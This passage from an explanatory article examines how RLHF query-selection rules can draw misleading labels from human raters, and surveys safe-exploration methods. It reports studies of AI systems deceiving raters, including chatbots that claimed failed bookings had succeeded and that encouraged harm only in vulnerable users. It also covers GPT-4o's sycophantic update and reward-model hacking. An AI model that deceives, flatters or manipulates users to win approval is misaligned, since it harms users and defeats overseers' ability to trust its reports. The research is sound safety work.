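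*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives a general theory of such cases. It assumes that a rater sees only some of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses the behaviour with the higher expected reward under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater as having seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good each behaviour looks to the rater rather than how good it is.

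Lang and colleagues consider a policy that looks best to raters but is not actually best. They prove that, compared with a truly optimal policy that does not look best, it must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy leads raters to overestimate its results more. In overjustification, it sacrifices real performance to stop raters from underestimating it. An assistant that installs software can show either fault if raters see only its log. A trusting rater may reward a log that hides an error, while a sceptical one may reward long messages that the user would rather not receive. The theorem assumes that raters always see the same thing when the same events occur.

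Exploration probably makes these mistakes more likely. Lang and colleagues note that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly which policy produced the behaviour would not be misled on average, because the rater could allow for that policy's tendencies. They consider this unrealistic even for ordinary queries. An acquisition rule that selects unusual responses would make those tendencies even harder to allow for, since raters form their expectations from the responses they usually see.

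Some uncertainty about rewards remains however many labels raters provide. Suppose two outcomes look identical to a rater, who considers them equally likely, and the labels imply an average reward of 0.6. The two rewards could be 1.0 and 0.2, or both could be 0.6. An ordinary reward model would estimate 0.6 for each outcome, and its measured uncertainty would shrink as labels accumulated. A learner that accounted for what raters could see would stay uncertain about each reward, so a lower confidence bound could still protect users. In four small simulations where the rater's beliefs were known, such a learner found the best policy three times, and ordinary RLHF never did.

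### From reward maximisation to acquisition rules

The policies in these experiments were trained to earn a high reward, whereas an acquisition rule only chooses which available responses raters see. Choosing this way usually involves much weaker selection. Picking one response from 100 changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most about 3.6, while the summarising policies that Xu and colleagues trained on an ordinary reward model reached 9.2 with a KL penalty and 192.6 without one.

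In online training, however, the candidates come from a policy that has already been optimising the learned reward, so any persuasive errors it has picked up can reach raters even if the developers choose queries at random. The acquisition rule can then increase their share. Suppose 2% of a policy's responses are persuasive but bad. A random pair includes at least one of them 4% of the time. A rule that selected one whenever the candidates included one would show them in 28% of queries with 16 candidates per prompt, and in 87% with 100. These are upper limits, because no real rule selects rater exploits so reliably.

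No one knows how close real rules come to these limits. There appears to be no published study comparing how often human raters err on queries with high and low acquisition scores. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* found large savings using simulated raters, so its results don't show how people would have judged the selected pairs.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, though it used language models instead of human raters. It shows that choosing queries can expose a bias that would otherwise cancel out. Suppose a judge favours longer answers by 10 percentage points on half of all comparisons and shorter answers by 10 points on the other half. In a random sample, the two errors balance. If the rule for choosing queries draws three quarters of them from the first half, the labels favour longer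 answers by 5 points overall. Checking the judge on random comparisons would not reveal this overall bias.

Du and colleagues used 17 judges to test several rules on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They measured how far each resulting policy fell short of one based on human preferences.

| How the comparisons were chosen | Average shortfall (thousandths) |
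|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 |
| Random | 4.88 |
| Entropy, a measure of unpredictability | 13.42 |
| D-optimal design, which seeks information about all the reward weights | 2.45 |

The entropy rule left the policy worse than it had been before any new labels, while the D-optimal design did about twice as well as random selection. Du and colleagues do not explain why the entropy rule did poorly. It may have selected comparisons that the judges got wrong, or near-ties that provided little information. All the rules that used the judges predicted human choices with similar accuracy, between 57.1% and 58.3%. The experiment shows that the choice of queries matters when judges are biased, but it does not show that exploratory queries attract errors.

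### Which rules carry the most risk?

Without direct measurements, we can only compare the rules by how they work. Optimistic rules, such as the upper confidence bound and double Thompson sampling, are probably the riskiest, since a persuasive bad response can easily look like the best one. A wrong label also does more damage under these rules, because the response they select already has a chance of being deployed.

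The slot-machine gambler who overrates a machine loses money on it and lowers the estimate. But if a response keeps fooling raters, their labels won't correct the overestimate. After the misleading labels, B's upper bound is 1.6, still the highest of the three, so the optimistic rule would keep selecting B and collecting more misleading labels.

The rules that Mehta and colleagues propose concentrate this risk further, because they select the prompts where a wrong choice could do the most harm. This makes correct labels on those prompts especially valuable, but it also makes labeling errors especially harmful.

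Infomax carries less direct risk because it can query responses that developers would not deploy anyway, such as E and F in the earlier example. If E fooled a rater and its estimate rose from −2 to −1 with an uncertainty of 0.5, its lower bound would be −1.5, and the cautious policy would still deploy A. The mistake could do more harm indirectly, since training on E's label may also distort a reward model's estimates for better responses. Infomax also stops querying a response once the reward models agree on it, so it collects fewer misleading labels about that response, but it won't revisit the error.

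Rules that select near-ties run a different risk, because rater biases change more labels when the responses are close in quality. Suppose a superficial feature, such as length, sways raters as much as an extra 0.5 of reward would. If two responses are equally good, the one with the feature wins 62% of the time instead of 50%. If the response with the feature is worse by 3, its chance of winning rises only from 5% to 8%. Volume removal, which selects queries whose answers would exclude many possible reward functions, has a related weakness. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), it responds to noise in the rater's answers rather than to a lack of data.

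The survey also observes that most acquisition rules rely on uncertainty, and that a good rule may need to consider other things, including how simple the query is. Developers can use uncertainty to estimate how much they could learn from a correct answer, but not how likely the rater is to give one. A response unlike those the reward model was trained on may well be unfamiliar to the rater too, so the queries that look most valuable could also be the ones that raters answer least reliably.

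### Honest judgements and the choice of rater

Selection can bias a model even if no rater is fooled. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies the effect of choosing which person judges which item. Suppose Alice tends to be strict about health advice and Bob about politics. Giving Alice the health responses and Bob the political ones produces more "unsafe" labels than the reverse, even though both answer honestly and do the same amount of work.

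To test this, they used recorded judgements of chatbot safety and chose who would rate each response based on people's past judgements. They kept each person's workload, the number of judgements per response and the required demographic mix the same. In one split of the data, a model trained on the resulting labels flagged 72.37% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 15.64% when the assignment ignored past judgements. In another split, the share rose only from 0% to 5.02%. On ratings of road hazards, choosing the raters this way could move the model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100.

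These assignments were deliberate attempts to steer the model, so they don't show how much an ordinary acquisition rule would shift it. But some active methods, including Dual Active Learning, choose the rater along with the query. Such a rule could repeatedly match certain people with certain topics because their answers seem informative, and unintentionally shift the learned reward.

Some recorded answers may not be stable preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent raters tended to err in a particular direction rather than at random. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. People often form an opinion only when someone asks for it, and a query rule that favours unfamiliar responses may make this happen more often.

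Exploratory queries can also show raters disturbing material. If the policy can produce violent or abusive text and raters have judged little of it, the reward model will be uncertain about such text, and a rule that selects for uncertainty will choose it. Besides distressing raters, a run of such queries could change how they judge the next ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard method treats disagreement between raters as noise that averages out with enough labels. Available datasets usually don't directly record a rater's state or what the rater saw earlier, so developers can't check whether disturbing queries affected the labels that followed.

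## How can exploratory queries be made safer to judge?

Developers can keep exploratory queries realistic, avoid comparisons that raters are likely to get wrong, and check the labels that would change what they deploy. These measures reduce confusion and careless mistakes, but they help much less against a response that fools most people, because the raters' answers then look consistent and confident.

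### Asking about imagined behaviour

A robot that learns about danger by trial and error has to crash before anyone can label the crash. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that avoids this by asking people about imagined behaviour. ReQueST constructs short sequences of behaviour using a model of the environment that predicts the result of each action. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of four networks learns to predict the labels. The agent starts acting only after this training.

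ReQueST constructs four types of query:

- **Most uncertain.** The networks disagree most about these steps, so a label is likely to change their predictions.
- **Highest predicted reward.** If the user finds this behaviour bad, the query has exposed a reward-model exploit before deployment.
- **Lowest predicted reward.** These queries add examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary data.
- **Most novel.** These differ most from anything the user has labelled, which helps early on, when disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty.

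In one task, an agent crosses a square to reach a goal while avoiding a trap in the upper right. It starts in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right corner when deployed. In the first examples, reward increased as the agent moved up and right towards the goal, so the reward model predicted even more reward beyond the goal. The queries with the highest predicted reward were therefore in the upper right corner, and the user corrected the mistake by labelling them neutral.

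The final reward model detected every unsafe state, and the deployed agent never entered one. Two baselines queried the user only about behaviour that occurred in the training environment. They detected no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that the baselines would rarely reach the trap during training. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines.

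### Keeping queries realistic

A search for the most uncertain or novel behaviour can produce nonsense that nobody can judge. ReQueST therefore chooses the query that maximises

usefulness + λ × log-likelihood,

where usefulness is the score for one of the four query types and the likelihood comes from the environment model. The log-likelihood falls as a query becomes less realistic. Suppose a strange query has a usefulness of 0.9 and a log-likelihood of −40, while a plausible one has 0.6 and −10. With λ = 0, the strange query wins. With λ = 0.02, the scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so the plausible one wins.

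The best λ differed by task. An intermediate value worked best for recognising handwritten digits, where the test used digits missing from the training environment. In the navigation task, λ = 0 worked best, though Reddy and colleagues tried only zero and the strictest realism, and had built the task to favour zero. In a car-racing game, where training and deployment were alike, the strictest realism worked best. Realism seems to do little harm when deployment resembles training, but it can prevent queries about new situations.

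Reddy and colleagues also argue that people find unrealistic queries hard to interpret. Their experiments could not test this, because simulated users supplied the labels from the true reward function.

For a language model, the natural equivalent of the realism term is the log-probability of a response under the reference policy. Adding it would exclude most gibberish, but a persuasive wrong answer can be fluent and fairly probable. A realism term therefore protects raters much better from confusing queries than from misleading ones.

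### A test with human contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see. Labelling took another ten hours. For each clip the network generated, a contractor drew a curve showing how the reward should rise and fall. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 had the highest or lowest predicted reward. No clips were chosen for uncertainty or novelty.

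Training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which Rahtz and colleagues summarise as an order-of-magnitude reduction. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were caused by contractors' mistakes while exploring. The ReQueST agent was less capable, collecting two apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

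The experiment shows that people can give useful labels on imagined behaviour, including behaviour chosen for its extreme predicted reward. However, an agent falling off a cliff is easy to recognise as a failure. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people recognise unsafe states, and they warn that future systems may find ways of tampering that people cannot recognise. Their main results are also about the agent's behaviour, so they do not show whether contractors made more mistakes on extreme clips than on random ones.

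### Questions that raters can answer

Suppose a household robot is learning how fast its user wants it to move, and any speed up to 10 metres per second is possible. If it uses volume removal, which selects queries to exclude as many reward functions as possible, it may ask the user to compare 4.9 with 5.1. The answer would halve the range of possible speeds, but people can't tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues prove in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that volume removal even gives its highest score to a query with two identical options.

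They instead choose the query with the largest

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − the rater's own uncertainty.

The first term measures how poorly the learner can predict the answer. The second measures how unpredictable the answer would be if the learner knew the reward function. Suppose the learner gives each option a 50% chance, so the first term is 1 bit. If every plausible reward function also gives each option a 50% chance, the second term is 1 bit and the gain is zero. If half the functions give the first option a 99% chance and half give it 1%, the second term is only 0.08 bits and the gain is 0.92 bits. Infomax uses the same idea but measures uncertainty by variance.

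Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot. Participants found the information-gain questions easier. In both simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

An easy question in this sense is one the learner predicts the rater will answer confidently. But a rater may be confident about a persuasive wrong answer. Bıyık and colleagues also acknowledge that their method works only as well as its model of the human.

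In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured whether human answers were correct. Labellers compared clips of a simulated walking robot and could skip unclear pairs. The baseline chose the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most, while CLARIFY first favoured pairs whose clips were likely to look clearly different.

| | Largest disagreement | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that labellers answered | 53% | 63% |
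| Answers that matched the true reward | 67% | 87% |
| Final policy's score | 266 | 421 |

This is the closest available comparison of acquisition rules by how often people label the chosen queries wrongly. It covers one task, with three runs per rule and no random-query baseline, and it concerns clips that are hard to tell apart rather than misleading ones. Even so, it suggests that choosing queries by disagreement alone can produce many wrong labels.

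In a test with simulated labellers, choosing only the clearest pairs reduced success on a dial-turning task from 77.5% to 61.3%. Mu and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of variety among the queries.

Developers also need to handle skipped questions carefully. If they record "can't tell" as a tie, the reward model learns that the two responses are equally good and becomes less uncertain about both. If they discard the answer, the uncertainty remains, and a cautious policy will keep avoiding the unfamiliar response. Letting raters skip may also improve the remaining labels. In a test reported in *DAPPER* (2025), people could not distinguish about 60% of the most similar pairs of robot behaviours, but over 80% of the answers they gave were correct.

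### Acquisition rules that expect mistakes

Active learning methods often assume that raters are always right. The simplest correction is to assume that each answer has a fixed chance of being random, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) and Christiano and colleagues do. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), by Huang, Zong and colleagues, describes how to estimate each rater's error rates together with the true preferences. Neither correction directly predicts which responses will mislead people.

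In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) assume that raters make more mistakes on items the model is uncertain about, and that more skilled raters make fewer. Their method assigns raters to minimise the worst predicted error and limits the total predicted error when selecting items. In most of their classification tests, it was the most accurate method or close to it. They did not test it on preferences between responses.

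Accounting for rater errors can change which query is worth asking. In the previous section's example, the learner expected each label on B to be right 90% of the time. If B is equally likely to be good or bad, a label that accurate would provide 0.53 bits of information. But raters favoured a bad B 70% of the time, so the label provided only 0.05 bits. A less interesting query that raters answer correctly 80% of the time would provide 0.28 bits, and a rule that used the true error rates would choose it.

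Estimating those rates is difficult. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a separate reliability weight for every comparison. A weight of 1 means the label matches the true preference, 0.5 means it is random, and 0 means it reverses the true preference. Training lowers the weights of labels that do not fit the rest, which works only if most comparisons are reliable. If most raters prefer a persuasive bad response, the method may lower the weights of labels from the few who noticed the flaw.

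*SPEAR* (2026) uses a rater's earlier abstentions to predict which queries the rater can answer, and gives more weight to those likely to get an answer. Its rater was a vision-language model rather than a person. This weighting can avoid wasting queries on indistinguishable options, but a rater who is confidently wrong does not abstain.

### Repeated labels and expert audits

Repeated labels can average out a rater's inconsistency. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response only 68% of the time.

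Errors that raters share are harder to remove. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6%. If each rater had independently had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual vote did worse, evidently because some sentences were hard for most raters.

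Voting does not always help people detect deception. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected three to five human answers per question. Across three sets of deception questions, voting raised accuracy from 77.8% to 83.3% on one, left it at 73.3% on another, and lowered it from 43.8% to 42.2% on the third.

An expert audit can catch errors that the original raters share if the expert has more time, knowledge or evidence than they had. Experts should concentrate on labels that would make the cautious policy deploy a new response. If these are 5% of all labels, a random audit of 100 labels will include only about five of them. If experts instead check 59 labels chosen at random from this group and find no mistakes, developers can be 95% confident that the group's error rate is below 5%, assuming the experts are right.

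The auditors should not see the reward model's score, because it could influence them. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. Annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics compared anonymous responses. They saw a reference answer but not the automatic scores, and could answer "cannot judge".

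Even careful comparisons can be biased toward longer responses. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared legal texts designed to differ in quality. They usually preferred the better text, but better texts also tended to be longer. After reversing which text was longer in 300 matched comparisons, the researchers estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the better texts' original advantage above chance. Length may be part of quality in legal writing, so this figure does not measure bias alone. The result is still a reason for auditors to include some comparisons in which the worse response is longer.

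### AI help for raters

An AI assistant can find evidence that a rater would miss, but it can also pass on its own mistakes. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI's verdict when it was confident and sent the other 280 of 1,918 sentences to human raters. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Showing the raters the AI's search results and selected quotations raised it to 91.3%. When the assistant also gave explanations, verdicts and confidence scores, the raters relied on it too much. As they gained experience, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate.

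Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were right, but 5.3 points and not statistically significant where they were wrong. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped on several tasks but not on deception, perhaps because the parts were about the content of a conversation rather than the AI's intentions.

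Other results are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases, people caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the benefit of its correct advice outweighed the harm from its errors. *DxHF* (2025) describes an interface that breaks responses into separate claims. The interface improved accuracy on a subset of comparisons but added 18 seconds to the average judgement, and some users found it distracting on simple comparisons.

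For exploratory queries, this evidence favours assistants that show raters sources, calculations or test results without saying which response is better. If an assistant that shares the reward model's errors also recommended a response, it could persuade an unsure rater to confirm one of those errors.

### Labelling disputed responses without a human

Bukharin and colleagues use a method called Adv-RM to label some of the hardest queries without a rater. It starts with the search described earlier, for responses that one reward model scores high and another scores low. It keeps those that score above the average for ordinary responses and on which the models disagree unusually strongly. It then pairs each one with an ordinary response that scores above average, and labels the ordinary response as preferred. They add about 1,000 of these comparisons to the human data, retrain the reward model,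 and repeat the search once.

The search found crude errors in leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Four people checked 50 comparisons for each reward model. They agreed that the disputed response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. For the second reward model, one AI judge agreed in only 24% of cases, so an AI critic may miss some errors that people notice.

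After this training, a policy could train for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. The best policy improved only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. The process used three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 comparisons made the final policy worse, probably because the new examples were too similar to each other.

Some of the automatic labels are probably wrong. In the human check, up to a fifth of the disputed responses were not worse than the ordinary ones, although some of these may have been about equal. If the same rate held in training, up to about 200 of the 1,000 labels would be unjustified. The responses most likely to be mislabelled are good answers of an unfamiliar kind, such as an original proof or an unusual but effective explanation, which one reward model scores highly and the other does not.

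A lower confidence bound stops the system from showing users response B from the first section, but favourable labels could later raise that bound. Adv-RM could instead add a permanent label that marks B as the loser of a comparison, and that label can be as wrong as one from a fooled rater. If B is actually good, the label reduces the reward model's uncertainty around a low estimate, and an optimistic rule may stop selecting B for human comparison.

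Developers could keep the search and have people label a sample of the responses it finds. These should be easier to judge than responses from a policy trained to win human approval, because Adv-RM looks for mistakes by reward models rather than by people. The check on real reward models suggests that people can easily spot most of these mistakes.

### Comparing acquisition rules by rater error

Developers could use items with known answers to measure how much more often raters err on optimistic queries than on random ones. Surveys already include some such items, but usually only to catch careless raters, and passing these checks is no evidence that a rater can spot a persuasive error. For example, *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) added three to every 50 questions, including one about whether desalinated water is more likely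 to come from a sea or a lake.

A suitable pool exists. Frick, Li and colleagues, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, provide 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, all labelled for correctness. A test could work as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of reward models on separate human comparisons.
2. Let four rules choose 300 pairs each: random selection, double Thompson sampling, infomax, and infomax with a filter for clarity. Allow only pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, so that every comparison has a known answer.
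3. Show each pair to three raters who do not know which rule chose it. Mix the rules in random order, and allow raters to answer "can't judge".
4. Repeat the test with responses from a policy optimised against the reward models, using a program to check the answers.
5. Retrain the reward models on each rule's labels, and count how often the response with the highest lower bound is wrong.

With 300 pairs, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 30%. It would need 7,200 judgements, which would take just under 300 hours at the pace of Jain and colleagues' raters, about 25 an hour.

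The researchers should count how often all three raters choose the wrong response. If each rater erred independently 25% of the time, this would happen on 1.6% of pairs. A much higher share would mean that repeated labels offer little protection against rater error. They should also count the mistakes that favour a response the reward model already overrates, because these labels reinforce its errors.

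If an optimistic rule produced more errors than random selection from the same responses, developers would have a reason to audit its queries or change the rule. If errors rose under every rule after the policy was optimised, the policy's training would more likely be the cause.

Correctness labels exist mainly for facts, mathematics and code, so this test would miss flattery and other faults of style. To cover these, the researchers could add pairs in which they make the worse response longer or more flattering, as *JudgmentBench* did with length.

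## What if the system must learn while people are using it?

The argument for optimistic queries assumes that a bad response has no effect beyond being seen by a rater. But some systems learn from the people they serve. Developers may train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a robot may have to act before anyone can judge the result. In these cases, an exploratory response is also a deployed one, and it affects the person who rates it.

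In the earlier example, ten queries about the bad response B added 8 to the cumulative regret but did not harm users. If the system gives B to users instead, they bear the whole loss. The slot-machine gambler can accept such losses because later winnings make up for them, but driving well after a car crash does not undo it. The response may also change how the user rates it, or interfere with the system that records the rating.

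### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

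The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes that the ratings probably increased the flattery, because they can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report testing the update without the ratings, so the size of their effect is unknown.

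User approval also influenced the decision to launch. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

A larger trial would not have solved the problem. Suppose 10,000 users compare two versions of a chatbot and 55% prefer the new one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 56%, so even a pessimistic developer would conclude that users prefer the update, whether or not flattery is the reason.

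OpenAI said it would block future launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if user trials went well. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. Volunteers would know they were trying something experimental, which would make them a little more like raters and less like ordinary users.

### Training on simulated users

A few months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a chatbot is trained only to maximize user ratings. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small chatbot with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and the researchers trained it on those ratings with KTO, which learns from single ratings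 instead of comparisons.

About 128,000 opening prompts covered four situations:

- **Therapy.** The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes replies that encourage it.
- **Booking.** The chatbot's booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error.
- **Advice.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful and gives higher ratings after doing it.
- **Politics.** The user likes replies that agree with their opinions.

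Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds, it was learning to encourage harmful behaviour and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The training had no exploration bonus, and the chatbot found these replies through random sampling alone. Williams and colleagues expect that better exploration would make manipulation more effective.

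In another version of the therapy test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Training favours this behaviour because it increases approval. If 98% of users approve only of honest advice and 2% approve only of encouragement, giving everyone honest advice gets 98% approval, while treating the two groups differently gets 100%. The average rating barely changes, although the most vulnerable users get harmful advice.

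The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy test, even when it made up 75% of the training data. In the booking test, the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model.

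Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call the advice setup unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show what training on exploitable ratings can do, but not how common such ratings are. They note that paid raters can be fooled too. But a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a user's messages may reveal which tricks will work on that person.

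### Optimism about reward and pessimism about harm

If the system must explore while people are using it, one policy can be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about harm. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021), short for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration", presents an algorithm that does this. The algorithm handles a finite number of situations and actions, and it learns over episodes that all start from the same situation. Every action brings a reward and a safety cost, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay below a fixed limit. The rewards, the costs and the effects of actions are unknown, but the algorithm starts with one policy that is known to be safe.

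The algorithm works as follows:

1. Use the safe policy for a set number of early episodes and record what happens.
2. Estimate the safety cost of each action, and add a penalty that is larger for actions with little data.
3. Estimate the reward of each action, and add a bonus that is larger for actions with little data. Also consider every plausible account of how the environment responds to actions.
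4. Choose the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. Use it for one episode, then return to step 2.

Suppose response A is safe, with a known cost of 0.1, and the limit on average cost is 0.2. Response B looks more rewarding, but its cost could be as high as 0.5. Always giving B would break the limit in the worst case. Giving B a quarter of the time and A otherwise has a worst-case average cost of 0.2, which is allowed. If the observed costs then lower the upper bound on B's cost to 0.2, the policy can give B every time.

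Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm uses keeps its expected cost within the limit. Over K episodes, the regret grows roughly in proportion to

S × H³ × √(A × K) / (limit − cost of the safe policy),

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. The denominator is the room for exploration, and halving it doubles the bound. In simulations, DOPE never exceeded the limit, whereas an algorithm that was optimistic about both reward and safety did. An earlier cautious algorithm also stayed within the limit, but it was so pessimistic that it used the safe policy for long periods and learned slowly.

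The guarantee covers average cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. For a chatbot, the average could stay within the limit while a few people are seriously harmed, such as the 2% in the therapy test. The learner must also observe the cost of each action. In the booking test, a user who wrongly believes the booking succeeded reports no harm. A learner that used this report as the safety cost would become increasingly certain that lying is safe.

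### Learning from what a mentor does

Some harms are too serious to learn about by causing them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward. An agent that can learn only by trying them has to guess. Neither optimism nor pessimism helps, because the agent knows equally little about both actions.

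A mentor who knows which action is safe can provide the missing information. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It keeps the most probable models until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then follows the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. This applies the max-min rule to the whole world instead of the reward alone.

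Before each action, the agent also estimates how well the mentor would do. It samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities. The mentor chooses the action if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero.

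Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event that is simple enough to compute, the agent's models include one that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Past experience can't rule this model out. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep it, every plan that immediately causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. This works even if the developers never anticipated or described the event.

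The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w,

where β is the share of belief that the agent covers and w is the initial probability of the model in which the event ends all reward. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999999%. The theorem also gives no protection against repeating a harm that has already occurred. No practical algorithm exists for the general case, because it would have to calculate probabilities for an enormous number of world models.

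### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid these calculations by measuring how similar situations are. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent aims to avoid it in every round. This is much harder than keeping the average error rate low. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds.

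The agent never observes these chances and learns only by asking the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. In each new situation, the agent picks an action using a standard learning method that favours policies that have agreed with the mentor. It takes that action only if the mentor has done the same in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise, it asks for help.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the number of rounds grows, the agent becomes almost as likely as the mentor to avoid catastrophe throughout, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero. The proof requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity. Without such a limit, any agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

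They also assume "local generalization", meaning that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again. The permitted loss of safety grows in proportion to the distance between the situations. This assumption serves as an uncertainty estimate. If two situations look close but require different actions, the agent confidently makes an error instead of asking.

The 2025 extension adds rewards, lets actions have permanent effects, and never resets the agent. Plaut and colleagues measure how far the agent's total reward falls short of what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This shortfall includes the reward lost by entering Hell, even if the agent acts as well as possible afterward. They prove that the average shortfall per round still approaches zero, as does the rate of asking for help.

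The bound on how often the system asks for help can fall extremely slowly, though. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T rounds. With ten numbers, cutting it to a tenth takes 10²² times as many rounds, and language models represent text with thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations. They suggest that starting with past data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

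*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent with no mentor. The agent can either follow an existing policy or do nothing, which always gives a reward of zero. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can cause unlimited harm, and the agent sees the result only if it acts. If situations can be extreme enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. The paper's algorithm acts only in situations close to familiar ones, and stops wherever it observes that acting is harmful. If situations are drawn from a fixed distribution, its average regret per round approaches zero.

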